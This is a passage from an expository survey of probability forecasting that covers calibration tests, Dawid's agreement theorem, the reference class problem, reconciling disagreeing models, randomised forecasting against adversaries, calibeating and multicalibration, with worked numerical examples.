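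In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville described sequences of coin tosses that pass every such selection test for a fair coin even though tails outnumber heads at every stage. A stricter test, which can detect patterns of this kind, lets an adversary bet at the forecaster's odds, starting with one unit of money and never going into debt. The forecaster fails if the adversary's fortune grows without limit. Dawid notes that two forecasters who both pass this test must also converge.

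A betting argument shows why forecasters would agree. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, and one forecaster values it at 30 cents and another at 50 cents, an adversary can buy from the first and sell to the second for a sure gain of 20 cents. If gaps of this size keep occurring, at least one of the forecasters loses without limit. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) develops results of this sort. Vovk credits Dawid with the first agreement theorem to use the algorithmic theory of randomness, which yields results for individual sequences of outcomes. But he considers the theorem's notion of agreement rather weak because it rests on selection rules. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) extends the game from forecasts of the next outcome to forecasts of the whole infinite future.

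### Nine categories of violence risk

The theorem is easiest to apply to the scale that sorts offenders into nine categories. Forecasters who know only an offender's category pass by stating the actual rate for each category, so any two who pass must state the same probability for every offender. For instance, if 55% of the people in category 7 commit a violent act after release, a forecaster who states 40% for that category fails when a tester selects it.

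Dawid calls a group's rate an "individualized risk" when someone applies it to a member of the group. In this example it equals the individual risk, but only because nobody knows anything about the offenders except their category. The example is also unusual because each of the nine numbers applies to infinitely many people, so a forecaster cannot change one without failing a test. In most applications, forecasters have more freedom.

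### Agreement only in the limit

A weather forecaster could state 99% on each of the first million days, switch to excellent forecasts afterwards and still pass every test, because a million errors don't affect the average over an infinite sequence. Any finite number of forecasts can be changed without affecting whether the forecaster passes. The theorem therefore doesn't assign a definite probability to any single case.

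Even infinitely many forecasts can differ, provided that the differences shrink. Suppose one forecaster gives every toss of a coin a 50% chance of heads, while another gives toss i a chance of

0.5 + 0.4/i,

which is 90% for the first toss, 70% for the second and 50.4% for the hundredth. The squares of the deviations from 0.5 add up to a finite total. In that case, as Dawid explains, any event that is certain for one of these forecasters is certain for the other as well, so a test that relies on such events can never discredit one and spare the other. He takes comfort from what he calls Jeffreys's law, the principle that we need not distinguish between theories if no amount of data could eventually do so. For long-run prediction this is reasonable, but it does not help anyone who must act on the forecast for the first toss.

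The theorem also requires the cases to form a single sequence, and their order can matter. *On Individual Risk* counts dependence on the order as a potentially serious limitation, although in 2004 Dawid had described the exact order as unimportant in the limit. The later view seems right, since rearranging an infinite sequence can change its event rate. If wet and dry days alternate forever, half of them are wet. If the same days are listed as two wet days, then one dry day, and so on, every day still eventually appears, but two thirds of the days on the list are wet. Unlike weather, the results of many students who sit many examinations, some of them repeatedly, have no natural order, and different orderings could lead to contradictory calibration requirements.

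The theorem also does not provide the forecasts. No general computable procedure exists for finding them from the data, and for some sequences of outcomes no forecaster passes all the tests.

### More information, different answers

Forecasters with different information bases need not agree. The constant forecast of 30% passes every test that uses only the calendar, and the forecasts of 65% and 15% pass every test that also uses yesterday's weather. The two forecasters never converge, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the second uses information outside the first one's base.

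The two sets of forecasts are still connected. Consider all the cases in which the forecaster with less information states 40%. If this forecaster is calibrated, the event rate among these cases is 40%. The forecaster with more information can identify the same cases, because the richer information base contains the poorer one. Calibration on this subset therefore requires the richer forecasts to average 40% as well, although they may vary widely from case to case. In the rain example, 30% of days follow a wet day and 70% follow a dry one, and

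0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%.

Dawid concludes from this that 40% can be the valid probability for people with limited information, even if the world is deterministic and someone with enough information could foresee every outcome. In such a world, the richest valid forecasts would all approach 0 or 1. Among the cases with a forecast of 40%, about 40% would have a richer forecast near 1 and the rest one near 0. People who lack the extra information gain nothing by speculating about these deeper risks, which they cannot observe and which depend on an arbitrary choice of what to count as information. Anyone who has the extra information should use it.

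In practice, more detail makes valid forecasts harder to achieve. For parole decisions, Dawid suggests that it may be worth restricting the forecaster to a few simple characteristics, which a statute could specify. The forecasts would distinguish less sharply between prisoners but would be more likely to be calibrated. A prisoner could still appeal on the ground that the list omitted something relevant to the case.

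### One person, many groups

The dependence on information is related to the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different event rates, and it is unclear which rate gives the person's own risk. One of Dawid's examples is the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next 12 months. An insurer could use the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or also account for smoking, diet and exercise, and each choice may give a different number. Using everything there is to know about Sam does not solve the problem, because the group shrinks until Sam is its only member.

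Choosing the smallest available group does not always work either, because sometimes neither group contains the other. Suppose a student called Karl has failed 10% of his examinations, and 60% of students fail Statistics. Both figures are relevant to the risk that Karl will fail Statistics, but the first leaves out the difficulty of the examination and the second leaves out his ability.

Karl's long-run failure rate in repeated attempts at the same examination would be a questionable measure of his risk at the start if chance events along the way determined that rate. Dawid supposes that each failure damages Karl's confidence and makes the next failure more likely, while each pass has the opposite effect. He compares this to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one green one, and returning each ball together with another of the same colour. The proportion of red draws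 settles down in the long run, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on luck in the early draws. The chance of red on the first draw is one half whatever the long-run proportion.

The problem arises in real medical advice. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid points out that the figure appears to come from a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, notes that the doctors chose to describe Jolie as a woman with a particular mutation and then presumably looked up the rate. Other doctors might have used other categories.

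Dawid calls this kind of reasoning group-to-individual inference. The aim is to derive a person's risk from event rates in groups, and he found no version that avoids the reference class problem. The 1985 theorem instead concerns individual-to-group inference, in which forecasters state a probability for each person by any method they like and testers compare these probabilities with event rates in groups. Testers can check the forecasts against all of Sam's groups, so nobody has to decide which one to take his probability from.

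Höltgen objects that Dawid's 1985 definition assumes that averages of outcomes converge, which more or less presupposes objective probabilities. The objection doesn't apply to the criterion as Dawid stated it in 2004, which requires only that the gap between the average forecast and the event rate tend to zero, so both may keep drifting up and down together. Höltgen proposes a definition that doesn't use infinite sequences. Forecasts are calibrated on a finite set of cases if they add up to the number of events, and this must hold on sets of cases in which the decision-maker has the same amount at stake. Forecasters who meet that standard can plan correctly for the total gain or loss, but they may still disagree about every person in the set.

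### What a calibrated score means for one person

Writers on algorithmic fairness often say that if scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score means the same thing for people of every race. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this ignores the reference class problem. In Hu's example, eight groups of equal size all receive a score of 8, which stands for an 80% forecast. Their event rates are as follows.

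| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the forecast is calibrated for each race, each age and each combination of the two. But the event rate is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk appears to be 80% if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. According to Hu, we can use calibration within groups to interpret Emily's score only if we already know which group is right for her.

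This criticism of the slogan is correct. If scores are calibrated within racial groups, people who know only Emily's score and race have no reason to adjust the 80%. Hu anticipates this reply and answers that people with little information may be forced to use a certain group, but that doesn't make it a good choice. The agreement theorem gives a more definite answer, but only relative to the information forecasters have. If race, age and sex are all the information they have, valid forecasts must approach the eight rates in the table, and Emily's is 70%. If forecasters also learn whether she has a job, her group may split into two with different rates. Calibration within a longer list of groups can improve the forecasts, but the meaning of a score will still depend on the information behind it.

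Hu also makes a stronger claim, that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, on the grounds that we can always form a group of the people for whom an imperfect predictor is wrong. The table provides a counterexample if the groups must be defined by features known in advance. A forecaster who states the eight rates is calibrated in every group that race, age and sex can define, but is far from perfect, with a Brier score of 0.1375 compared with 0.16 for a constant forecast of 80%. The people for whom the forecasts are wrong include the 30% of white women aged 20 who do not experience the event. Picking them out requires knowledge of the outcomes, which Dawid's rule for admissible selection forbids.

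Hu's argument regains some force when the features are very detailed. If no two people share a description, then any set of people can be defined by features, including the set of errors. Only the requirement to specify the groups before seeing the outcomes then excludes the set of errors.

### Reconciling two models

The theorem cannot settle an actual dispute between two forecasters, because nobody can observe an infinite sequence. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) showed that selecting the disagreements also works with finite data. Their procedure, Reconcile, is for two parties who accept the same data but have different models. The parties first choose how large a difference between forecasts must be to matter (ε) and the share of the population for which they can tolerate such differences (α). They then follow these steps.

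1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than ε. If these people make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Divide them into those for whom model 1 gives the higher forecast and those for whom model 2 does.
3. In each part, measure the event rate and compare it with each model's average forecast. Choose the part and the model for which the part's share of the population times the squared gap is largest.
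4. Shift that model's forecasts in that part by the gap, and go back to step 1.

Suppose ε is 10 percentage points, α is 5% and the population is 1,000 people. For 200 of them, model 1 gives 60% and model 2 gives 30%, and the models agree on the other 800. If 70 of the 200 experience the event, the rate is 35%, so model 1 is 25 points too high and model 2 is 5 points too low. The parties lower model 1's forecasts for these people to 35%. The models are now 5 points apart, which is less than ε, so the procedure stops.

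The data can always show that one of the models is wrong. In a part where one forecast always exceeds the other by more than ε, the averages also differ by more than ε, so the event rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. As long as the procedure continues, the larger part contains at least a share α/2 of the population. The share times the squared gap is therefore at least

(α/2) · (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

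This also explains why the procedure ends. A correction lowers the model's Brier score by exactly the share times the squared gap, which is 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125 in the example. Roth and colleagues round each correction to a grid, which may halve the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16. Since Brier scores cannot fall below zero, two models with initial scores B₁ and B₂ need at most

16 · (B₁ + B₂)/(αε²)

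corrections. If both scores are 0.2, ε is 20 points and α is 5%, this comes to 3,200.

In practice the procedure needs far fewer rounds. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs on five datasets, including data on reoffending, income and credit. Each run started with two models of similar accuracy whose forecasts differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. It used a fifth of the dataset to make the corrections and another fifth to check the results. Every run ended after one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly all runs, no differences of more than 20 points remained in the data used for checking, and the models' errors generally fell. The experiments used simple models, such as decision trees and regressions, on tables of data, but the procedure doesn't depend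 on how a model produces its forecasts.

These results bear on what machine learning researchers call predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different forecasts. Roth and colleagues argue that it arises because developers search for the best model within a restricted class, such as decision trees of limited depth. Reconcile can produce a model outside that class. When two equally accurate models disagree substantially, the parties can improve at least one of them.

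The parties need fresh data that they did not use to build either model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they need about 1/(α³ε²) cases, whereas estimating the event rate to within ε in a single group that makes up a share α of the population takes about 1/(αε²). With α at 5% and ε at 20 percentage points, they need about 200,000 cases, compared with 500 for the single group. Roth and colleagues call their requirement remarkably small, mainly because it does not grow with the complexity of the models or the number of features, but it is considerable when α is small.

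### Agreement without truth

Reconcile corrects only the errors that a disagreement reveals. Each correction reduces the error, but the procedure stops once the models agree, which may be long before they are right. If two models both predict 30% for everyone in the thousand cases, where the event rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, it makes no corrections, and both models remain 10 points off in each group. Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth, and that outcomes alone cannot distinguish a 50% chance of rain every day from weather that was settled in advance.

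The agreed forecasts can also depend on the order in which the models are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled several models one after another on the income data, one order produced a final mean squared error of 0.155 and another produced 0.146. A critic can still challenge the result by proposing another model or by identifying a group for which the forecasts are wrong on average. Roth and colleagues show that a single sample, attached to the model for this purpose, can be used to test a very large number of such challenges. Each accepted challenge lowers the error, so the number of large corrections is limited however many critics there are.

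Two models can give similar probabilities and still lead to different decisions. If a hospital treats patients with a risk of at least 35%, forecasts of 34% and 36% lead to opposite recommendations. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) therefore extends the procedure so that the models approximately agree on the best action as well as on the probability.

The limit on how far reconciled models can differ is loose for small groups. Their average forecasts for a group that makes up a share m of the population can differ by up to α/m + ε. If α and ε are both 1%, the limit is 11 percentage points for a group containing a tenth of the population. For a group containing a hundredth, it is 101 points, which has no effect because forecasts can't differ by more than 100.

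Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% for whom the models still disagree. They cannot tell him which forecast is right, and the models' agreement about almost everyone else does not help him. But because few people are in his position, an institution could treat them differently, for example by referring their cases to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

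## Passing the tests whatever happens

A coherent forecaster is certain of passing Dawid's tests, but that certainty comes from the forecaster's own distribution. A method that passed on every possible sequence of wet and dry days would offer a stronger guarantee. No deterministic method, in which the record to date fixes the next forecast, can do this. A method that chooses its forecasts partly at random can do it without any knowledge of the weather, so passing the tests cannot prove that a forecaster has such knowledge.

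### Weather that contradicts the forecast

Suppose an adversary controls the weather, making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. A tester takes the days with forecasts below 50% as one test set and the remaining days as another. Both selection rules are admissible. It rains on every day in the first set, so those forecasts are more than 50 points too low. It never rains in the second set, so those forecasts are at least 50 points too high. At least one of the sets is infinite, and the forecaster fails the test on that set.

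The forecaster who states (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n begins with 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. The adversary's weather is dry, wet, dry, wet, dry, wet, and it keeps alternating, so anyone else could predict it perfectly. The forecaster passes the test of overall calibration, since half of the days are wet and the forecasts approach 50%. But it rains on every day given less than 50% and on none of the days given 50%.

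Oakes used a less extreme adversary, who makes it rain with probability f(x) when the forecast is x, where f(x) never equals x. If f(30%) is 50%, it rains in the long run on half of the days with a 30% forecast. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument with the cut-off at one half back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

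### How rare is failure?

Real weather is not chosen to defeat forecasters, so it matters how common such sequences are. Commenting on Oakes's paper, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every deterministic method fails the test of high and low forecasts on uncountably many sequences, and that uncountably many sequences defeat all computable methods at once. He concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that the sequences that defeat every computable method are still sparse in one sense, because every coherent forecaster whose probabilities a program can compute assigns the whole set of them probability zero.

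Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, answered with a different notion of size, taken from topology. It can be explained with a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated on high and low forecasts, and the second wants to prevent it. On each turn, the second player adds weather that contradicts the forecasts until the average error over the whole record is at least 25 points on either the high forecasts or the low ones. A long enough turn always achieves this, because every added day contributes an error of at least 50 points. The first player can bring both averages back toward zero, but the second raises one of them again on the next turn, so they never both settle at zero.

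Topologists call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the record out of it, and they call a property typical if it holds for all sequences outside a meagre set. Every deterministic forecaster fails on a typical sequence. Since there are only countably many computer programs, all computable forecasters fail together on a typical sequence.

Dawid and Belot are both right, because a set can have probability one and still be meagre. One example is the set of fair coin-toss sequences in which the proportion of heads settles at one half, since the second player could keep interrupting such sequences with ever longer runs of heads. Belot's theorem is therefore a poor guide to what weather to expect. But it weakens Dawid's reply, because the probability of zero in that reply comes from the forecasters whose reliability is in question. Belot objects that Bayesian rationality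 requires forecasters to be certain of success at a task while knowing that success is rare among the possibilities they consider. Belot adds that this need not trouble a pragmatic statistician, for whom calibration in the infinite long run is remote from practice.

*On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting* (V'yugin, 2006) bears more directly on Dawid's reply. It shows that a machine combining coin tosses with a computer program can produce, with probability as close to one as desired, a sequence on which no computable forecaster is calibrated, so such sequences are easy to generate. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem because the machine must have some small chance of stalling before it completes a sequence, and so does not define a full distribution that a program could compute and a forecaster could adopt.

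### Hiding the forecast

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster randomise each day by assigning probabilities to several possible forecasts and drawing one of them. They proved that a forecaster can do this so that the stated probabilities come arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, Foster and Vohra's technical report came out in 1991, but many editors rejected the paper outright, saying the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear in a journal.

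The adversary may know the forecasting method, including the odds of each day's draw, and may remember all past weather and forecasts. The only condition is that the adversary must settle each day's weather before seeing that day's draw. Otherwise the adversary could contradict the forecast as before, and randomising would achieve nothing. The condition is harmless for rain, because forecasts do not affect the weather. It is more restrictive for bank runs or elections, where people may read a forecast and act on it.

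A deterministic forecaster can also pass if the tests have no sharp cut-offs. V'yugin describes methods for tests in which a day's weight in a test set changes gradually with the forecast. In the alternating weather, days with forecasts of 49% and 50% would then count almost equally in every test set, and about half of those days are wet. The forecaster failed with the sharp cut-off at 50% because it separated forecasts that hardly anyone would treat differently.

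### The minimax argument

In 1995, during a lecture by Foster, Hart suggested a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result. It treats forecasting as a game over T days between a forecaster, who wants a small calibration error at the end, and a rainmaker, who wants a large one. The forecaster may use only m evenly spaced values, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% when m is 10.

Suppose first that the rainmaker must reveal a strategy before play begins. The strategy may involve chance and may depend on earlier weather and forecasts. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest permitted value, though two sources of error remain.

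Rounding changes each forecast by at most 1/(2m), which adds up to at most T/(2m) over T days. The other source is chance. On n days with the same forecast, the number of wet days typically differs from the sum of their probabilities by at most ½√n. The total over all m values is largest when the forecaster uses each value T/m times, and it is then

m · ½√(T/m) = ½√(mT).

Dividing both totals by T gives a bound on the expected calibration error:

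1/(2m) + ½√(m/T).

With more permitted values, rounding causes less error, but each value is used on fewer days, so chance averages out less. The bound for T = 1,000,000 is as follows.

| Permitted values (m) | Rounding | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00% | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1.58% | 1.63% |

The two terms are equal when m is T^(1/3), and the bound is then T^(−1/3), which is 1% for a million days. A rougher calculation drops the factors of one half, using T/m for rounding and √(mT) for chance, and gives 2%.

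In the real game, the rainmaker does not reveal a strategy in advance. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers this case. If the forecaster can keep the expected error to 1% after hearing any strategy of the rainmaker's, then a single randomised strategy keeps it to 1% against all of them. Hart remarks that this step resembles the fallacy of concluding that one woman is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. The step is valid here only because each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random.

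The theorem proves that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it. Simple procedures are known, however, and Foster and Hart describe one called forecast hedging in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022). One version only requires the forecaster to keep a tally for each permitted forecast, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, of how many more wet days have followed that forecast than it implied. The tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive. So either some value has a tally of zero, and the forecaster states that value, or the tally is positive for one value and negative for the next one up.

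Suppose it has rained on 6 more days than expected after forecasts of 40%, and on 3 fewer than expected after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster then states 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to these tallies. Rain would worsen the tally if the forecast is 40% and improve it if the forecast is 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. At these odds the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The tallies therefore grow too slowly to leave a large calibration error, provided that the permitted forecasts are close together. The forecaster uses no information about the weather except whether it rained on past days.

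### Many tests at once

This kind of tally guarantees only probability calibration. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extended the guarantee to selected subsets. Their theorem covers any countable list of rules that select days by past outcomes, and any division of the scale from 0 to 1 into countably many intervals. Each rule combines with each interval to give a test set, such as the days after rain with a forecast between 30% and 40%. They construct a randomised method whose average forecast matches the event rate in the long run on every test set, for every infinite sequence of outcomes.

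The list can include every rule that a computer program can apply to past outcomes (Foster and Vohra, *Calibration*, 2011). With all these rules on the list, the method passes Dawid's information-based test whenever the information base is the weather record. *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* (2011) gives guarantees for families of rules that cannot be listed one by one, as long as measures of the family's complexity are finite.

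Vovk and Shafer went beyond calibration to the betting tests that Ville's sequences make necessary. A bettor with two strategies can put half of the money into each and will become infinitely rich if either succeeds, so the forecaster needs to defeat only the combination. The same method works for any countable list of strategies. Vovk and Shafer warn against overrating it, because a strategy that receives a tiny share of the money takes correspondingly longer to expose a bad forecaster. The theorem about checking rules has a similar weakness, since it gives no date by which the forecasts must match the event rate on every rule in an infinite list.

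### What a pass is worth

Foster and Vohra write that a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge is indistinguishable, by the standard of calibration, from one who knows the true probabilities. Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends far beyond calibration. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing whatever those probabilities are, then some randomised method also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

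The proof again supposes that nature reveals its strategy first. Nature may choose at random among several probability laws for the weather, but that random choice amounts to a single law, and a forecaster who knew it would pass 95% of the time. A minimax theorem then shows that one method does as well without knowing the law. The problem arises because the test must be fair to every honest expert, however strange the weather.

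A failed test still counts against a forecaster, as Dawid intended, but the theorems weaken the case for using the tests to certify expertise.

A forecaster who begins in ignorance can still learn. In the Markov weather, the true chance of rain on days after rain is about 65%, so a method that must pass on those days has to end up stating roughly that figure. If the list also includes rules that compare its forecasts with an expert's, the argument behind Dawid's agreement theorem applies, and both can pass only if they eventually agree closely. But an expert is useful from the first day, whereas the ignorant method may need a very long record to become useful. Foster and Vohra note that calibration guarantees that the forecasts will look right in hindsight at some distant date, which is weaker than a guarantee that they will be right from then on.

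### Tests that ignorance cannot pass

Theorists have looked for better tests by dropping one or another of Sandroni's assumptions, and Foster and Vohra review the results. Dekel and Feinberg dropped the deadline, and their test examines an infinite sequence of outcomes and the whole forecasting method, including what it would have predicted if the weather had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing and in which any failure shows up in finite time, though this can take extremely long. When they restricted the test to using only the forecasts actually made, as most practical tests do, ignorant forecasters could pass again.

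Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that makes it computationally hard for forecasters to hide their ignorance. The sequence of outcomes encodes a number followed by a list of its possible factors, and forecasters fail if they gave a low probability to a correct list that then appears. Checking the list is quick, but a forecaster who can always pass must be able to find the factors, and no fast method of doing so on an ordinary computer is publicly known. The survey recommends suspicion when a forecaster passes a simple test but is vastly more complicated than the test.

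Another approach, taken by Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, restricts the laws that the weather may follow. They consider only laws that a forecaster can learn from data and that eventually leave little more to learn about the distant future. Forecasters must name a date by which they will know enough to predict long-run frequencies sharply, and an uninformed forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But an honest expert may also fail if the real weather follows a law outside the permitted class.

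### Comparing forecasters

An ignorant forecaster is easier to expose when an informed one is available. Feinberg and Stewart proposed testing each forecaster on subsets defined by the others' forecasts, much as Dawid selected the cases of disagreement in his agreement proof. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify that forecaster within a fixed time and with any desired reliability.

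These methods depend on secrecy and on having a real expert among the forecasters. An impostor who knows the rival's method and the basis of the comparison faces a known test, so Sandroni's theorem applies. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass.

### Scoring accuracy as well

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, concluded that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the event rates in their level sets, and the refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within those sets. Any forecaster can bring the calibration score close to zero by randomising, but a low refinement score requires knowledge to sort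 the days into sets that are mostly wet or mostly dry.

Suppose that wet and dry days alternate, and one forecaster states 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. This forecaster has a calibration score of 0.0625 and a refinement score of zero. A forecaster who always states 50% has a calibration score of zero and a refinement score of 0.25. The first forecaster is miscalibrated but has the better Brier score and clearly understands the weather better. A tester can use the Brier score to rank forecasters but not to certify a single forecaster, because the lowest achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is, which the tester does not know.

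Foster and Hart then asked whether an expert can gain calibration without losing refinement. Their procedure replaces each forecast with the proportion of wet days among the earlier days that had the same forecast. They proved that, in the long run, whatever the weather, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration score. They call this "calibeating". The procedure is essentially the recalibration that Dawid had found incoherent, now with a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's beliefs, but it cannot improve on the original forecaster's sorting of the days.

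*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the procedure works by treating each original forecast value as a separate prediction problem. Over the days that share a forecast value, the total squared error of a running average exceeds that of the best fixed number by an amount that grows only like the logarithm of the number of days. The average excess per day therefore tends to zero if the forecaster uses a limited number of values. The paper also shows how to compete with N forecasters at once, with extra total error that grows only like log N.

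The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated, but a randomised procedure can achieve calibration while retaining the expert's knowledge. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, showed that about 1/ε³ days are enough for a calibration error of ε and a Brier score within ε² of the original forecaster's refinement score, if that forecaster uses at most about 1/ε different values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million days would give a calibration error of roughly 1% and a Brier score within roughly 0.0001 of the refinement score. The calibration error is of the same order as in the minimax argument, so retaining the expert's knowledge takes little extra time.

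Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, examined whether these guarantees hold for scores other than the Brier score. They considered bounded proper scores, under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating the true probability. In any decision problem with bounded gains and losses, the loss to a user who takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct is such a score. Forecasts that are calibrated in the usual sense are also calibrated under all of these scores. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore ensure that a user who acts on the forecasts could not have done noticeably better by switching to some other action on all the days with a given forecast.

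Calibeating under one proper score does not guarantee calibeating under another. Foster and Hart constructed two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, the first of which calibeats the second under the Brier score but not under another bounded proper score. The simple running average works for every proper score that varies smoothly enough with the forecast. To cover all bounded proper scores, they use a randomised procedure that groups the days by both the original forecast and its replacement.

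## Making forecasts calibrated in many overlapping groups

A hospital or bank usually has a sample of past cases with known outcomes, a model that needs correcting, and new cases from the same population. In this setting there is no adversary, so the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. A simple procedure can make the forecasts approximately calibrated in a very large collection of overlapping groups by repeatedly finding a group in which they are miscalibrated and correcting them there.

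### Why separate recalibration fails

If the groups don't overlap, an analyst can calibrate the forecasts in each group separately. Within a group, the analyst takes all the cases with forecast v and replaces v with the event rate among them. In the thousand cases with a forecast of 30%, this changes the forecast to 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Neither correction affects the other, because nobody belongs to both groups.

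Suppose the groups are women and people over 65, and that among people with a forecast of 30%, the event rate is 40% for women and 20% for those over 65. A 70-year-old woman with that forecast has two replacement forecasts, and averaging them doesn't guarantee calibration in either group. Making the corrections one after the other doesn't work either, because the second changes forecasts that the first had corrected.

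Dividing the population into cells that don't overlap, such as women over 65 and younger women, works poorly when there are many groups. Twenty groups can produce more than a million cells (2²⁰), most with few cases or none. An analyst who cares only about the 20 groups also needs far less than calibration in every cell.

### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define multicalibration with a tolerance α, for example 5 percentage points. Forecasts are α-calibrated on a group if the analyst can exclude a share of its members no larger than α so that, for every forecast value v, the true rate among the remaining members with that forecast is within α of v. Forecasts are α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if they are α-calibrated on every group in it.

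The definition lets the analyst set aside some members of a group, because a few forecast values may occur too rarely within the group to check. It measures errors relative to the size of each group, so forecasts that are 10 points off throughout a small group violate it, even though they add little to an error weighted by population share. Because of this, the collection can include only groups above some minimum size.

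Hébert-Johnson and colleagues decide which groups to include by imagining an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then presents a group that did better than its forecasts. The forecaster may have been lazy, or the group may just have been lucky. They hold the forecaster responsible for every group that a simple computation on the features, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, could have identified in advance. This rule adds a limit on the tester's computation to Dawid's limit on what the tester may know. The groups need not be defined by race or sex. If a simple rule can pick out the members of a disadvantaged community who are likely to repay a loan, the requirement prevents a lender from giving them the community's average forecast.

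Multiaccuracy is the weaker requirement that the average forecast be right in every group. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, write the two conditions side by side. If c(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, they are

multiaccuracy: E[c(X) · (Y − p(X))] ≈ 0

multicalibration: E[c(X) · (Y − v) | p(X) = v] ≈ 0, for every value v in use

An ordinary linear or logistic regression with one indicator variable per group is enough to meet the first condition. At the best fit, no change to a group's coefficient reduces the loss, so the errors in that group add up to zero in the data used for fitting.

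Multiaccuracy does not prevent overconfidence. The forecasts of 20% and 60% in group A, where the event rate was 40% in both halves, had the right average. Gopalan and colleagues show that one extra condition per group rules such forecasts out:

E[c(X) · p(X) · (Y − p(X))] ≈ 0

If r(X) is the true event rate and the condition holds exactly, then E[c·p²] = E[c·p·r], and so E[c·p²] ≤ E[c·r²] by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the group's average forecast is also right, its forecasts cannot be more spread out than its true rates. The forecasts of 20% and 60% fail the condition because p · (Y − p) averages −0.04 in group A instead of zero. This condition is much easier to satisfy than calibration at every forecast value, and Gopalan and colleagues define a hierarchy of such conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

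### The correction procedure

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm for multicalibration works as follows.

1. Start with any forecasts, such as 50% for everyone or those of an existing model.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. For each group and each interval, collect the members whose forecasts lie in the interval, and skip the set if it is very small.
3. Compare the set's event rate with its average forecast. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to every forecast in the set, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.
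4. Repeat until no set needs correcting. Then give all the cases in each interval their average forecast.

For multiaccuracy, the analyst leaves out the intervals and shifts the forecasts of whole groups.

A correction in one group can spoil the forecasts in another, so it is not obvious that the procedure ever ends. The proof follows the mean squared error. Suppose a set M makes up a share μ of the population, and its event rate exceeds its average forecast by Δ (a negative number if the forecasts are too high). After the correction, the squared error of a case in M is

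(Y − p − Δ)² = (Y − p)² − 2Δ(Y − p) + Δ².

The average of Y − p over M is Δ, so the average squared error in M falls by 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Forecasts outside M don't change, so the mean squared error in the whole population falls by μΔ². Replacing adjusted forecasts below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1 can only reduce the error further, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

Reconcile, the procedure for two models that disagree, ends for the same reason. The mean squared error cannot fall below zero. If the procedure corrects only sets with a share of at least m and a gap of at least α, it can make at most

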